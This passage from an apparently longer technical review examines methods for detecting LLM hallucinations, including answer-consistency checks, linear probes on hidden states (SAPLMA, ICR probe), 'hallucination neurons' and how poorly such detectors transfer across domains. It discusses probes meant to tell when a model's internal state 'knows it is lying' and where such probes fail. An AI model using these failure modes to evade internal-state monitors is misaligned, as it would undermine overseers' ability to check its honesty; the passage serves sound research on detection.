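Checking whether answers agree can also raise too many false alarms when the answers are long. SelfCheckGPT generates extra answers and looks for contradictions with the original. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth's question-answering data, using a small GPT-4 model or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate three new answers. It caught 92–94% of the wrong answers, but only about 21% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

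Checking whether models agree works better for citations than for summaries or long answers, because two models that recall the same paper should give the same title, while two that draw different details from the same passage may both be right. The check still requires the original prompt and access to at least one model, which reviewers of a finished paper seldom have.

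## Classifiers that read the model's internal states

An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, in which case a classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart. The model's activations may still differ, because recalling a memorised author list and generating a plausible one are different computations. Anyone who can run the model can record its activations and train a classifier on them.

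### Why an error might show inside the model

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some record of whether a sentence was true to predict what comes next. In ordinary text, "The sun orbits the Earth" often comes before a remark that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to come before something about the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well must represent the two sentences differently. The argument works best for famous falsehoods, because text rarely goes on to correct obscure errors such as a wrong page number.

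A model can write a sentence that it internally represents as false, because it picks one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Azaria and Mitchell give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger". Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so those words are a likely choice. But Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no country name can correctly follow "the republic of".

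A model can also give a wrong answer because the correct one's probability is split among several wordings. If six correct wordings each have a probability of 10% and one wrong answer has 15%, a model that always gives the most likely wording will be wrong, even though the correct wordings add up to 60%. A model that samples its words at random will also sometimes pick a wrong one.

In all these cases, the model has information that conflicts with what it wrote. If it never learned the fact, there is no such conflict, and a probe would instead have to detect that the model doesn't know the fact.

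### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually judge a whole statement from the hidden state of its last token, because only that state can reflect the entire sentence. They judge one part of an output, such as the author list of a reference, from the hidden states of the tokens inside that part.

Suppose the state at the chosen token and layer is a list of $d$ numbers, $h_1$ to $h_d$. The probe takes their weighted sum, with learned weights $w_1$ to $w_d$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the result through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

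$$p = \sigma(w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The result $p$ is the probe's estimated probability that the output is wrong.

Training looks for weights that make $p$ high for wrong outputs and low for correct ones. With $y_i = 1$ for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, the program minimises

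$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

A made-up model with two numbers per state illustrates the procedure. Two wrong outputs have the states (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two correct outputs have (0, 1) and (2, 3). No cutoff on either number alone separates the wrong outputs from the correct ones, because their values alternate. But the first number is larger than the second in both wrong outputs and smaller in both correct ones.

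The weights start at zero, so every output gets 0.5. Apart from the penalty term, each training step adds the average of $(y_i - p_i)h_i$ to the weights. This moves them towards the states of wrong outputs and away from those of correct ones. With a step size of 1, the first step gives weights of (0.25, −0.25), so the wrong outputs score 0.56 and the correct ones 0.44. Further steps make the weights larger in the same direction. At (2, −2), the wrong outputs score 0.88 and the correct ones 0.12, and a new output with the state (2, 1.5) would score 0.73. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because these four points can be separated perfectly.

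Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can generally fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even labels assigned at random. Its score on the training data therefore means very little, and it has to be tested on held-out examples to see whether it has learned anything.

Choosing which layer to probe can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. Researchers typically train a probe at several layers and keep the one that scores best, but that score is partly luck, so a fair test needs examples that weren't used to choose the layer. The best layer also depends on the model and the text. With OPT-6.7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2022, Azaria and Mitchell got their best results at layer 20 for statements they supplied and at layer 28 for sentences the model had written. With Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, layer 16 was best for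 supplied statements.

### From SAPLMA to recent probes

Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, was an early attempt to tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. It is a small nonlinear neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing the correct value with another from the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

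To check that SAPLMA wasn't just memorising its training data, Azaria and Mitchell retrained it with shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, and they conclude that the network is too small to memorise its examples. That explanation seems unlikely, because the network has about 1.1 million weights for roughly 5,000 statements. Five passes through the data were probably too few for it to memorise them. The comparison does show that the real labels are easier to learn than random ones.

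Azaria and Mitchell always tested SAPLMA on a topic they had left out of training, so the accuracies they report measure transfer to new topics. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested SAPLMA within the same datasets, alongside newer detectors. The table gives AUROC averaged over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
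| ICR probe | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the model's word probabilities | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The method in the last row measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, adjusted for length. It needs no training or hidden states.

Semantic entropy measures something similar for meanings. A program collects several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

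$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would give ln 3, or 1.10. Two wordings of the same date would fall into one group and add nothing.

Answering every question several times takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes. Vaddi and Vaddi describe these as linear probes that predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong, because the training target is how much the model's own answers to a question differ in meaning. Semantic entropy probes score lower in the table partly because the other two probes were trained on correctness labels from the same dataset used to test them.

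The ICR probe is based on how a token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. In each layer, the attention part adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part adds information stored in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues estimate which part dominated the change by comparing two lists of proportions, the share of the token's attention that went to each token in the context and how strongly the change in its state points towards each of those tokens' states.

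The score for a layer is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For example, if attention splits 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the change splits the same way, the score is 0, which suggests that attention drove the change. If the change instead splits 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.19 (the maximum is 0.69), which suggests that the feed-forward part contributed more. This measure is indirect because attention transforms the information it moves, so the two lists could differ even if the feed-forward part did nothing.

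Averaging over the tokens leaves one score per layer, and a small network learns to predict errors from these few dozen scores. The network has about 16,000 weights and doesn't require anyone to choose a layer. On HaluEval with Qwen2.5, the score from layer 11 alone had an AUROC of 0.769, and the full probe reached 0.800. The ICR probe beat SAPLMA in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, losing only on TriviaQA with Qwen and Llama, but its average lead was under three points.

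Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, combined the layers differently, with a classifier that learns how much weight to give each one. After trying 130 designs, he reached an F1 of up to 0.82 on HaluEval. This result gives little reason to prefer hidden states over text, because Chundru and Biswas's text-only detector scored at least as high on each of the three HaluEval tasks they tried. Preiß also tried to locate the exact wrong words in longer texts. Because nearly all the words in such texts are correct, his method reached an accuracy of up to 96% even though it marked the errors imprecisely.

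The results for references are better. Chen and colleagues' citation probes did well on the field they were trained on. Those tests used new topics and the model's own mistakes, so the scores are more meaningful than a high score on errors that ChatGPT was asked to write.

### Hallucination neurons

A probe on a hidden state uses thousands of numbers at once. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether a few individual neurons would do. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the neurons are intermediate numbers, ten thousand or so per layer in a small model. Each neuron $j$ has an activation $z_j$ and a fixed output vector $v_j$, and the layer adds up all the products $z_jv_j$. Gao and colleagues define a neuron's contribution as the length of its own product divided by the length of the total:

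$$c_j = \frac{\lVert z_jv_j\rVert}{\lVert z_1v_1 + \dots + z_mv_m\rVert}$$

The paper describes this as the fraction of the information at that token that comes from the neuron, but the value can exceed 100% because neurons can cancel each other out. For example, if one neuron adds (3, 4) and the rest add (−3, 0), the total is (0, 4). The neuron's contribution is then 5/4, or 125%.

To get clear examples, they asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer, and the researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over those words and, separately, over the rest of the response. The classifier had to pick out the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, so that it wouldn't choose neurons that are active in any answer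 or any sentence. (The formula printed for the labels has right and wrong answers swapped, apparently by mistake.)

The classifier is a linear probe with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$ instead of the usual sum of squares. The sum of squares barely penalizes small weights, so it leaves most weights small but not zero. The absolute-value penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds. Most weights end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

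In the six models tested, the classifiers used between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, that was about 35 neurons. On new TriviaQA answers, half right and half wrong, the classifiers were correct 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A few dozen neurons therefore carry a good deal of information about errors, but random ones also beat guessing, so the information must also be spread widely through the model.

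A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the H-neurons affect behaviour. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user objected, and gave harmful instructions. The pattern had exceptions, and the smaller models changed more.

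Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons drive a general tendency to comply, with hallucination as one result. Their scaling tests support the claim about compliance. When choosing the penalty's strength, they also checked how well the models answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed, but they don't report the results. It's therefore unclear whether suppressing the neurons makes a model state fewer falsehoods when it answers an ordinary question.

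In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) report that switching off the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. They take the drop from switching the neurons off as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but if these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The drop could still fit the compliance account, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If the model declined more often with the neurons switched off, its accuracy would fall even if it made fewer false claims.

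Detection held up better. On new examples from the same dataset, their classifiers had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. Another run on NQ-Open gave 0.702, so these numbers are fairly unstable. When the researchers resampled the training data, two runs typically shared only around 60–80% of their selected neurons.

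The absolute-value penalty makes this likely. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and small variations in the data determine which one it selects. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier hadn't selected. So the H-neurons are better thought of as samples from larger groups than as the place where hallucination happens. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers, which also lost most of their advantage in unrelated domains, selected only partly overlapping sets of neurons when retrained with different random seeds.

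### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Gao and colleagues looked for neurons associated with wrong answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues instead looked for signs that a model recognises the person or thing in the question. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. According to Cavus and colleagues, some of the features Ferrando and colleagues found track whether the model knows about an entity, and features found in base models also affected what the chat versions did.

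Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their account, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about a famous athlete but declines one about an unknown person.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. The name suppresses the refusal, and the model fills the gap with a likely value. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew. Kalai is a computer scientist with many papers, so his name may well be familiar to the model even though his birthday isn't. Nobody has traced that answer inside DeepSeek, so this is only an illustration. The account also fits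 *HalluHard*, where most errors concerned real but obscure things.

A detector based on familiarity would catch fabrications about names the model doesn't recognise, but would miss those that occur when the model recognises a name without recalling the fact. To catch both, it would also need to measure whether the model recalls the fact.

### What a successful probe is reading

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting falsehood itself, the model's uncertainty (meaning its answers would vary) or unfamiliarity with the subject, or the question's difficulty (how often the model gets it wrong). These properties occur together in most datasets, but the following cases separate them.

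| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Falsehood and uncertainty | A model invents the same package name in all ten runs. The name is false, but the answers agree. |
| Falsehood and unfamiliarity | "Thomas Edison invented the telephone" is false, but Edison and the telephone are both very familiar. |
| Falsehood and difficulty | A model answers one question correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. Only some answers are false, but the question is equally hard each time. |
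| Uncertainty and unfamiliarity | Asked for Einstein's shoe size, a model may give a different number each time, though it has read a great deal about Einstein. |
| Uncertainty and difficulty | Asked to name any French city, a model may vary its answer and almost always be right. |
| Unfamiliarity and difficulty | DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, though the letters are as familiar as anything could be. |

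The classifiers that Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues built can't separate falsehood from difficulty, because both teams trained them only on questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Every false answer in the training data came from a hard question and every correct one from an easy question, so a classifier could have scored perfectly by recognising hard questions and ignoring the answers. The researchers removed questions with both right and wrong answers to get cleaner labels, but those questions would have shown whether the classifiers were detecting falsehood or difficulty.

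SAPLMA's scores on a few individual sentences suggest that the classifier responded to both truth and familiar wording. Azaria and Mitchell report that it gave "The Earth is flat" a 3% chance of being true, although the sentence is common and OPT rated it as much more probable than the true statements in their comparison. So SAPLMA's scores didn't simply track how likely the words were. But it gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 99% and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 5%, although the second sentence is also true and just uses a rare word for the same job.

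The best-known evidence that such probes don't detect truth is their failure on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of the statements in a set of scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes trained on almost no negations. Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing.

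A probe that ignored the "not" would have given each negated statement the same label as the original, and so been right only about 18% of the time. The actual probes did better than this, so they must have responded to the negation to some extent, but not enough.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, along with the original scientific facts. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not elsewhere. This second test was hard, though. The added negations made up about 3% of the training data, so classifying them correctly would have improved the probe's training performance very little. The probe was also trained on the un-negated version of every test statement, with the opposite label, so anything it had memorised would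 have pushed it towards the wrong answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that trains probes without labels, but this didn't help, and accuracy was 50–57%. The method trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, as their truth values must. A probe can also meet this condition by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, and the probes mostly learned to do this.

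The main reply, from *Truth is Universal* (2024), is that models do represent truth, but along two directions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated. For example, a true plain statement might have the internal state (1, 2) and a false one (−1, −2), while a true negated statement has (1, −2) and a false one (−1, 2). A probe trained only on plain statements could learn the weights (1, 2). It would score the true and false plain statements 5 and −5, but the true and false negated ones −3 and 3, which reverses the correct order. If the training data had equal numbers of both kinds, only the first number would be useful, and a probe that used it alone would classify all four statements correctly.

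This would explain scores below 50%, and it can be fixed by training on enough negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had already accepted that more negations would probably produce better probes. Their deeper worry is that many other features can also correlate with truth. A probe might instead have learned "true and commonly believed" or "found in textbooks". These features are harder to rule out because researchers choose training statements whose truth nobody disputes. Widely believed falsehoods would separate truth from common belief, but researchers would have to collect them one by one and check each label.

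Negation matters less for detecting hallucinations than for the philosophical question, because invented names, dates and references rarely contain a "not". Common belief is a bigger concern, because a model's errors tend to be answers that sound right, and a probe that measures how widely people accept a claim would fail to flag them.

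## Transfer to new subjects, tasks and datasets

Detectors usually lose accuracy when their training and test data come from different sources. The loss ranges from a couple of points of AUROC to almost all of a detector's advantage over guessing. The studies with the worst results changed more than the subject between training and testing, so the cause of the loss isn't immediately clear.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

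The neuron study by Vaddi and Vaddi is the most varied test. Its classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in their training domain and 0.563 in the other five, a gap of 0.220. The gap appeared for all five models, ranging from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear relation to model size. The table gives the averages for four of the domains.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Law | Science | Moral judgement |
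|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.604 | 0.634 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.698 | 0.552 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.802 | 0.572 |
| Moral judgement | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 0.846 |

Transfer between law and science stands out, with scores of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. In Mistral-7B, those scores were 0.873 and 0.845, not far below those of classifiers trained on the domain they were tested on. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects require structured logical reasoning and that errors in both come from the same faulty process.

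Other transfers scored worse than guessing. Of the 150 cross-domain scores for individual models, 42 are below 0.5. The lowest is 0.210, for a classifier trained on Nemotron-Mini-4B's judgements of vulnerable code and tested on 66 of its moral judgements. For Phi-3.5-mini, the law classifier scored 0.256 on 192 moral judgements. Guessing would almost never give scores that low on so many answers, so these two classifiers probably did tend to rank answers in reverse.

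Vaddi and Vaddi interpret them as interference, in which neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But the direction varies between models. The law classifier's score on moral judgements was 0.256 for Phi and 0.374 for Mistral, but 0.747 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.779 for Nemotron. Most of the models had a strong signal in one direction or the other, although the average score was 0.552, which is close to chance.

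A more mundane possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the classifiers respond to which answer the model gave. The moral questions have only two possible answers. Suppose half of 100 actions are acceptable and half are wrong, and a model condemns ten of the acceptable ones but makes no other mistakes. All its errors are condemnations, so a classifier that simply flags condemnations as errors would get an AUROC of 0.72. If another model's only mistakes were to judge ten wrong actions acceptable, the same classifier would score 0.28. A classifier trained in another domain could easily favour one verdict by chance.

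Vaddi and Vaddi also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, using 200 new questions per domain. Switching off a domain's neurons changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points in that domain and 0.01 points in others. Tripling their activations had little more effect, and no change was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the neurons are markers of errors rather than causes. The lack of a significant effect also undercuts their warning that suppressing one domain's neurons could increase hallucination in another.

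### What changed besides the subject

Three of the six tasks have little to do with recalling facts: labelling the sentiment of financial news, judging actions and spotting vulnerable code. The other three are closer to factual recall. They cover trivia, school science and law, where the model picks the legal holding that matches a case.

Leaving out the other three domains barely narrows the gap between scores inside and outside the training domain. Across trivia, law and science alone, the averages are 0.820 inside and 0.615 outside, a gap of 0.205. So the odd choice of tasks isn't the main reason for the poor transfer.

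The answer format is harder to rule out. The trivia answers are free text, while law and science are the study's only multiple-choice sets. Transfer between law and science averaged 0.710, but transfer between trivia and either of them averaged 0.568. Classifiers may therefore transfer between law and science because both are multiple-choice, not because both require logical reasoning. The moral and code tasks also share a format, with two possible answers each, but classifiers hardly transferred between them (0.530 and 0.508). This is only weak evidence that format doesn't explain everything, because the classifiers barely worked on code in the first place.

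Some of the test sets are also tiny. The one for Llama's moral judgements had only 26 items. If half were errors, a classifier that guessed would score anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73. The trivia classifier outscored the moral classifier on these items, 0.876 to 0.805, which is unlikely unless chance played a part.

Scores were unstable even on larger sets. Llama's finance classifier scored 0.890 in its own domain in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness check, with a 95% interval of 0.529 to 0.777. The averages changed much less, from 0.783 in the main results to 0.793 in the check. The overall gap is therefore fairly secure for these tasks, but results for any single pair of domains in one model should be treated with caution.

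### A rule that ignores the answer

The shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found relies on the three tasks in RAGTruth: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data ("data-to-text"). Their main comparison used responses from LLaMA-2 7B. Their reported precision and recall imply the following test-set counts.

| Task | Responses | With errors | Correct |
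|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 150 | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 150 | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 450 | 226 | 224 |

The researchers then wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 errors (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct responses (12%).

The rule flags only the wrong response in 48% of pairs of one wrong and one correct response, and it flags both or neither in 47%. These ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.48 + 0.47/2, or 0.712.

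The published detectors did little better. SAPLMA scored 0.704, a semantic entropy probe 0.714, and two versions of ReDeEP 0.733 and 0.746. For LLaMA-2 13B, whose error rates differed even more between tasks, the rule scored 0.809 and the better version of ReDeEP 0.824.

ReDeEP's apparent skill came from differences between the tasks. It scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text, but 0.732 on all three together. The combined score can be higher than every separate score because most pairs of responses then come from different tasks. A detector that gives data-to-text responses higher scores will order many of those pairs correctly, even if it can't find the errors within any task.

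Detectors could easily take this shortcut because the model's activations reveal the task type. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, which is full of brackets and labels, and a linear probe on the last layer identified those prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.0). This proves only that a probe could use the task type, and the detectors may also have used other information. Dubanowska and colleagues don't fault the dataset, whose creators reported results for each task separately. They recommend comparing any new detector with a crude rule that relies on such a shortcut.

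### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and did the reverse with some detectors. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Detector | Within RAGTruth | Within SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
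| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 | – |

Almost every transfer score is close to what guessing would achieve. Training logistic regression only on RAGTruth's question-answering task didn't help: it scored 0.509 on SQuAD, although that task and SQuAD both involve answering questions from a passage.

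These results are less conclusive than they appear. ReDeEP never worked on SQuAD, so its results there can't show that transfer made it worse. Both datasets also test whether answers are faithful to a passage, not whether they are true. The labeling differed too, with people judging RAGTruth and a larger Llama model judging SQuAD by comparing the answers with reference answers.

The researchers also seem to have calculated some of the scores in a problematic way. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the sparse-autoencoder classifier caught 41 of the 52 errors and passed 62 of the 98 correct answers. The average of the two rates is 0.711, the same as the AUROC the paper reports for that task. The reported figure therefore apparently comes from the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts. The same is probably true for logistic regression and the random forest, since their AUROC and recall are nearly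 always equal.

After training on SQuAD, the sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every RAGTruth response, and its AUROC, calculated from those verdicts, was exactly 0.500. An AUROC calculated this way is 0.5 whenever a detector gives every output the same verdict, even if its underlying scores still rank the outputs well.

Some of the near-random results may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold rather than a lost signal. A bad threshold doesn't explain SAPLMA's AUROC of only 0.552 on SQuAD, however, because that AUROC seems to have been calculated from the detector's scores.

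Detectors that learn no weights can also transfer poorly. ReDeEP, for example, needs someone to choose several settings. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.622 for LLaMA-3 8B with settings chosen on Dolly, but 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that current detectors are unlikely to generalise, but they accept that some pairs of datasets might give much better results.

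### Partial success between similar datasets

Detectors transfer between some pairs of datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained the ICR probe on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three, and its AUROC was always at least 0.66. The average drop was 8.61%, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for semantic entropy probes. It's unclear whether these are percentage points or relative losses, but either way the ICR probe's average AUROC on new datasets would be roughly 0.68 to 0.75, depending on the model.

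Zhang and colleagues attribute their detector's successful transfer to its focus on how hidden states change between layers, but SAPLMA, which uses the hidden states themselves, lost less than two points more than their detector did. The similarity of the datasets probably explains most of the success, since all four ask questions with short factual answers.

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar loss. Its probes' AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower when the training data came from other datasets. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of outputs in the class being detected, so a score can drop between datasets just because that class is rarer. With Qwen-3-4B, the transferred probe scored 73.12 on one question-answering dataset, CoQA, and 48.73 on another, PopQA. Judging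 which result is better would require the error rates on both datasets.

Preiß found that his detectors didn't generalise across the datasets HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact. ReFact contains long texts with fake facts hidden in them, so the type of text changed as well as the questions.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on which tasks are similar enough for detectors to transfer between them. The study used ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, common-sense puzzles, arithmetic and film-review sentiment, with two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained linear probes on one dataset at a time.

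Their probes read the tokens of the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the probe would read only "Hartford". This made a large difference on familiar data. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the answer scored 0.85, while one on the last token of the response scored 0.71.

To count signals that had flipped direction, Orgad and colleagues subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.45 became 0.55. Even a guessing probe can't score below 0.5 on this scale, so the probes' scores on new datasets, most of which were above 0.5, are weaker evidence of transfer than they first seemed. By the same method, the score of 0.210 in the six-domain study would become 0.790.

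The transferred probes rarely did better than a much simpler method that needs no training. This method takes the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token.

Orgad and colleagues gave the probes an advantage by choosing the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. This makes the probes' failure to outperform logits more damaging. It doesn't prove that the probes had learned to detect the model's confidence, but someone without labels from the new dataset would have little reason to use them instead of logits.

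Probes did transfer with some success between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA, the film roles and HotpotQA, which all ask a model to recall facts. They also transferred among three tests of common-sense reasoning and, for unexplained reasons, from trivia to arithmetic but not the other way. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals of truth for different skills. This is fairly good news for detecting factual hallucinations, because transfer from trivia to film roles is much closer to what a user would need than transfer from trivia to sentiment.

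### Changing only the subject

Few studies change the subject while keeping the question format, and history seems untested. Detectors can still work well after smaller shifts. For example, Chen and colleagues' citation probes did well on new topics within computer science.

The best test of a larger shift, from general knowledge to medicine, is in *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026). Yao and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The task is still question answering, although the style of the questions and the rate of errors may differ.

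Their method, QAOD, tries to remove information about the subject before the probe sees it. Write $q$ for the hidden state at the last token of the question and $a$ for the state at the last token of the answer. The method subtracts the part of $a$ that points in the direction of $q$:

$$v = a - \frac{a \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\, q$$

For example, if $q$ is (2, 0) and $a$ is (3, 4), the part of $a$ along $q$ is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 4). The idea is that a medical question and its answer share much information about medicine, so the remainder should be a better indication of whether the answer is right. A small network then classifies the remainders from several layers.

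The table compares this probe with SAPLMA and with SINdex, a method that generates ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. SINdex needs no labels, so it has only one score per model. All scores are AUROCs on BioASQ.

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, transferred | QAOD, trained on BioASQ | QAOD, transferred | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
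| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

When tested on a new subject, SAPLMA lost most of its advantage over guessing, and two other older probes scored between 0.45 and 0.66. QAOD lost only about two points. This is the strongest evidence that a trained detector can still work after a change of subject, though it comes from one target dataset and one random seed.

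Generating ten answers still worked better than the transferred probe for all four models. The probe is faster, adding only about 2% to the time needed to produce one answer.

In further tests on the two Qwen models, a probe that read only the question scored 0.711 and 0.730 on BioASQ. Such a probe can detect only how difficult a question is for the model, and this ability apparently transfers from trivia to medicine. QAOD scored only four to six points higher, so much of what it detects may also be difficulty.

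The explanation about removing the subject is also only partly convincing, because part of the improvement must come from something else. A probe on the unmodified answer states, with layers and neurons chosen the same way, scored 0.661 and 0.724, well above the 0.553 and 0.636 of SAPLMA, which also uses answer states. For the larger model, removing a random direction instead of the question's gave 0.726, about the same as removing nothing.

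Transfer from medicine to law looks promising but is harder to interpret. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe used to decide when a model should stop and look something up. The researchers trained it on medical questions, then applied it unchanged to 1,101 law questions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The model answered 42.2% of the law questions correctly with an average of 2.36 searches per question. It answered 28.5% correctly with no searches, and 40.0% with another method that averaged 4.48 searches. The difference between the two search methods is about 25 questions and could be chance, but reaching similar accuracy with about half the searches is useful.

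The researchers take this as support for a general signal of failed recall. But they measured the accuracy of the whole system, so the result doesn't show how well the probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the system with one that searched equally often at random moments would help, because even badly timed searches can supply a missing fact.

### When the ranking survives but the alarms fail

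AUROC doesn't measure what share of the outputs a detector flags are errors, which matters a great deal in use. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct outputs, both in its original domain and in a new one. If errors are rarer in the new domain, a much smaller share of the flagged outputs can be errors. The table shows this for 1,000 outputs.

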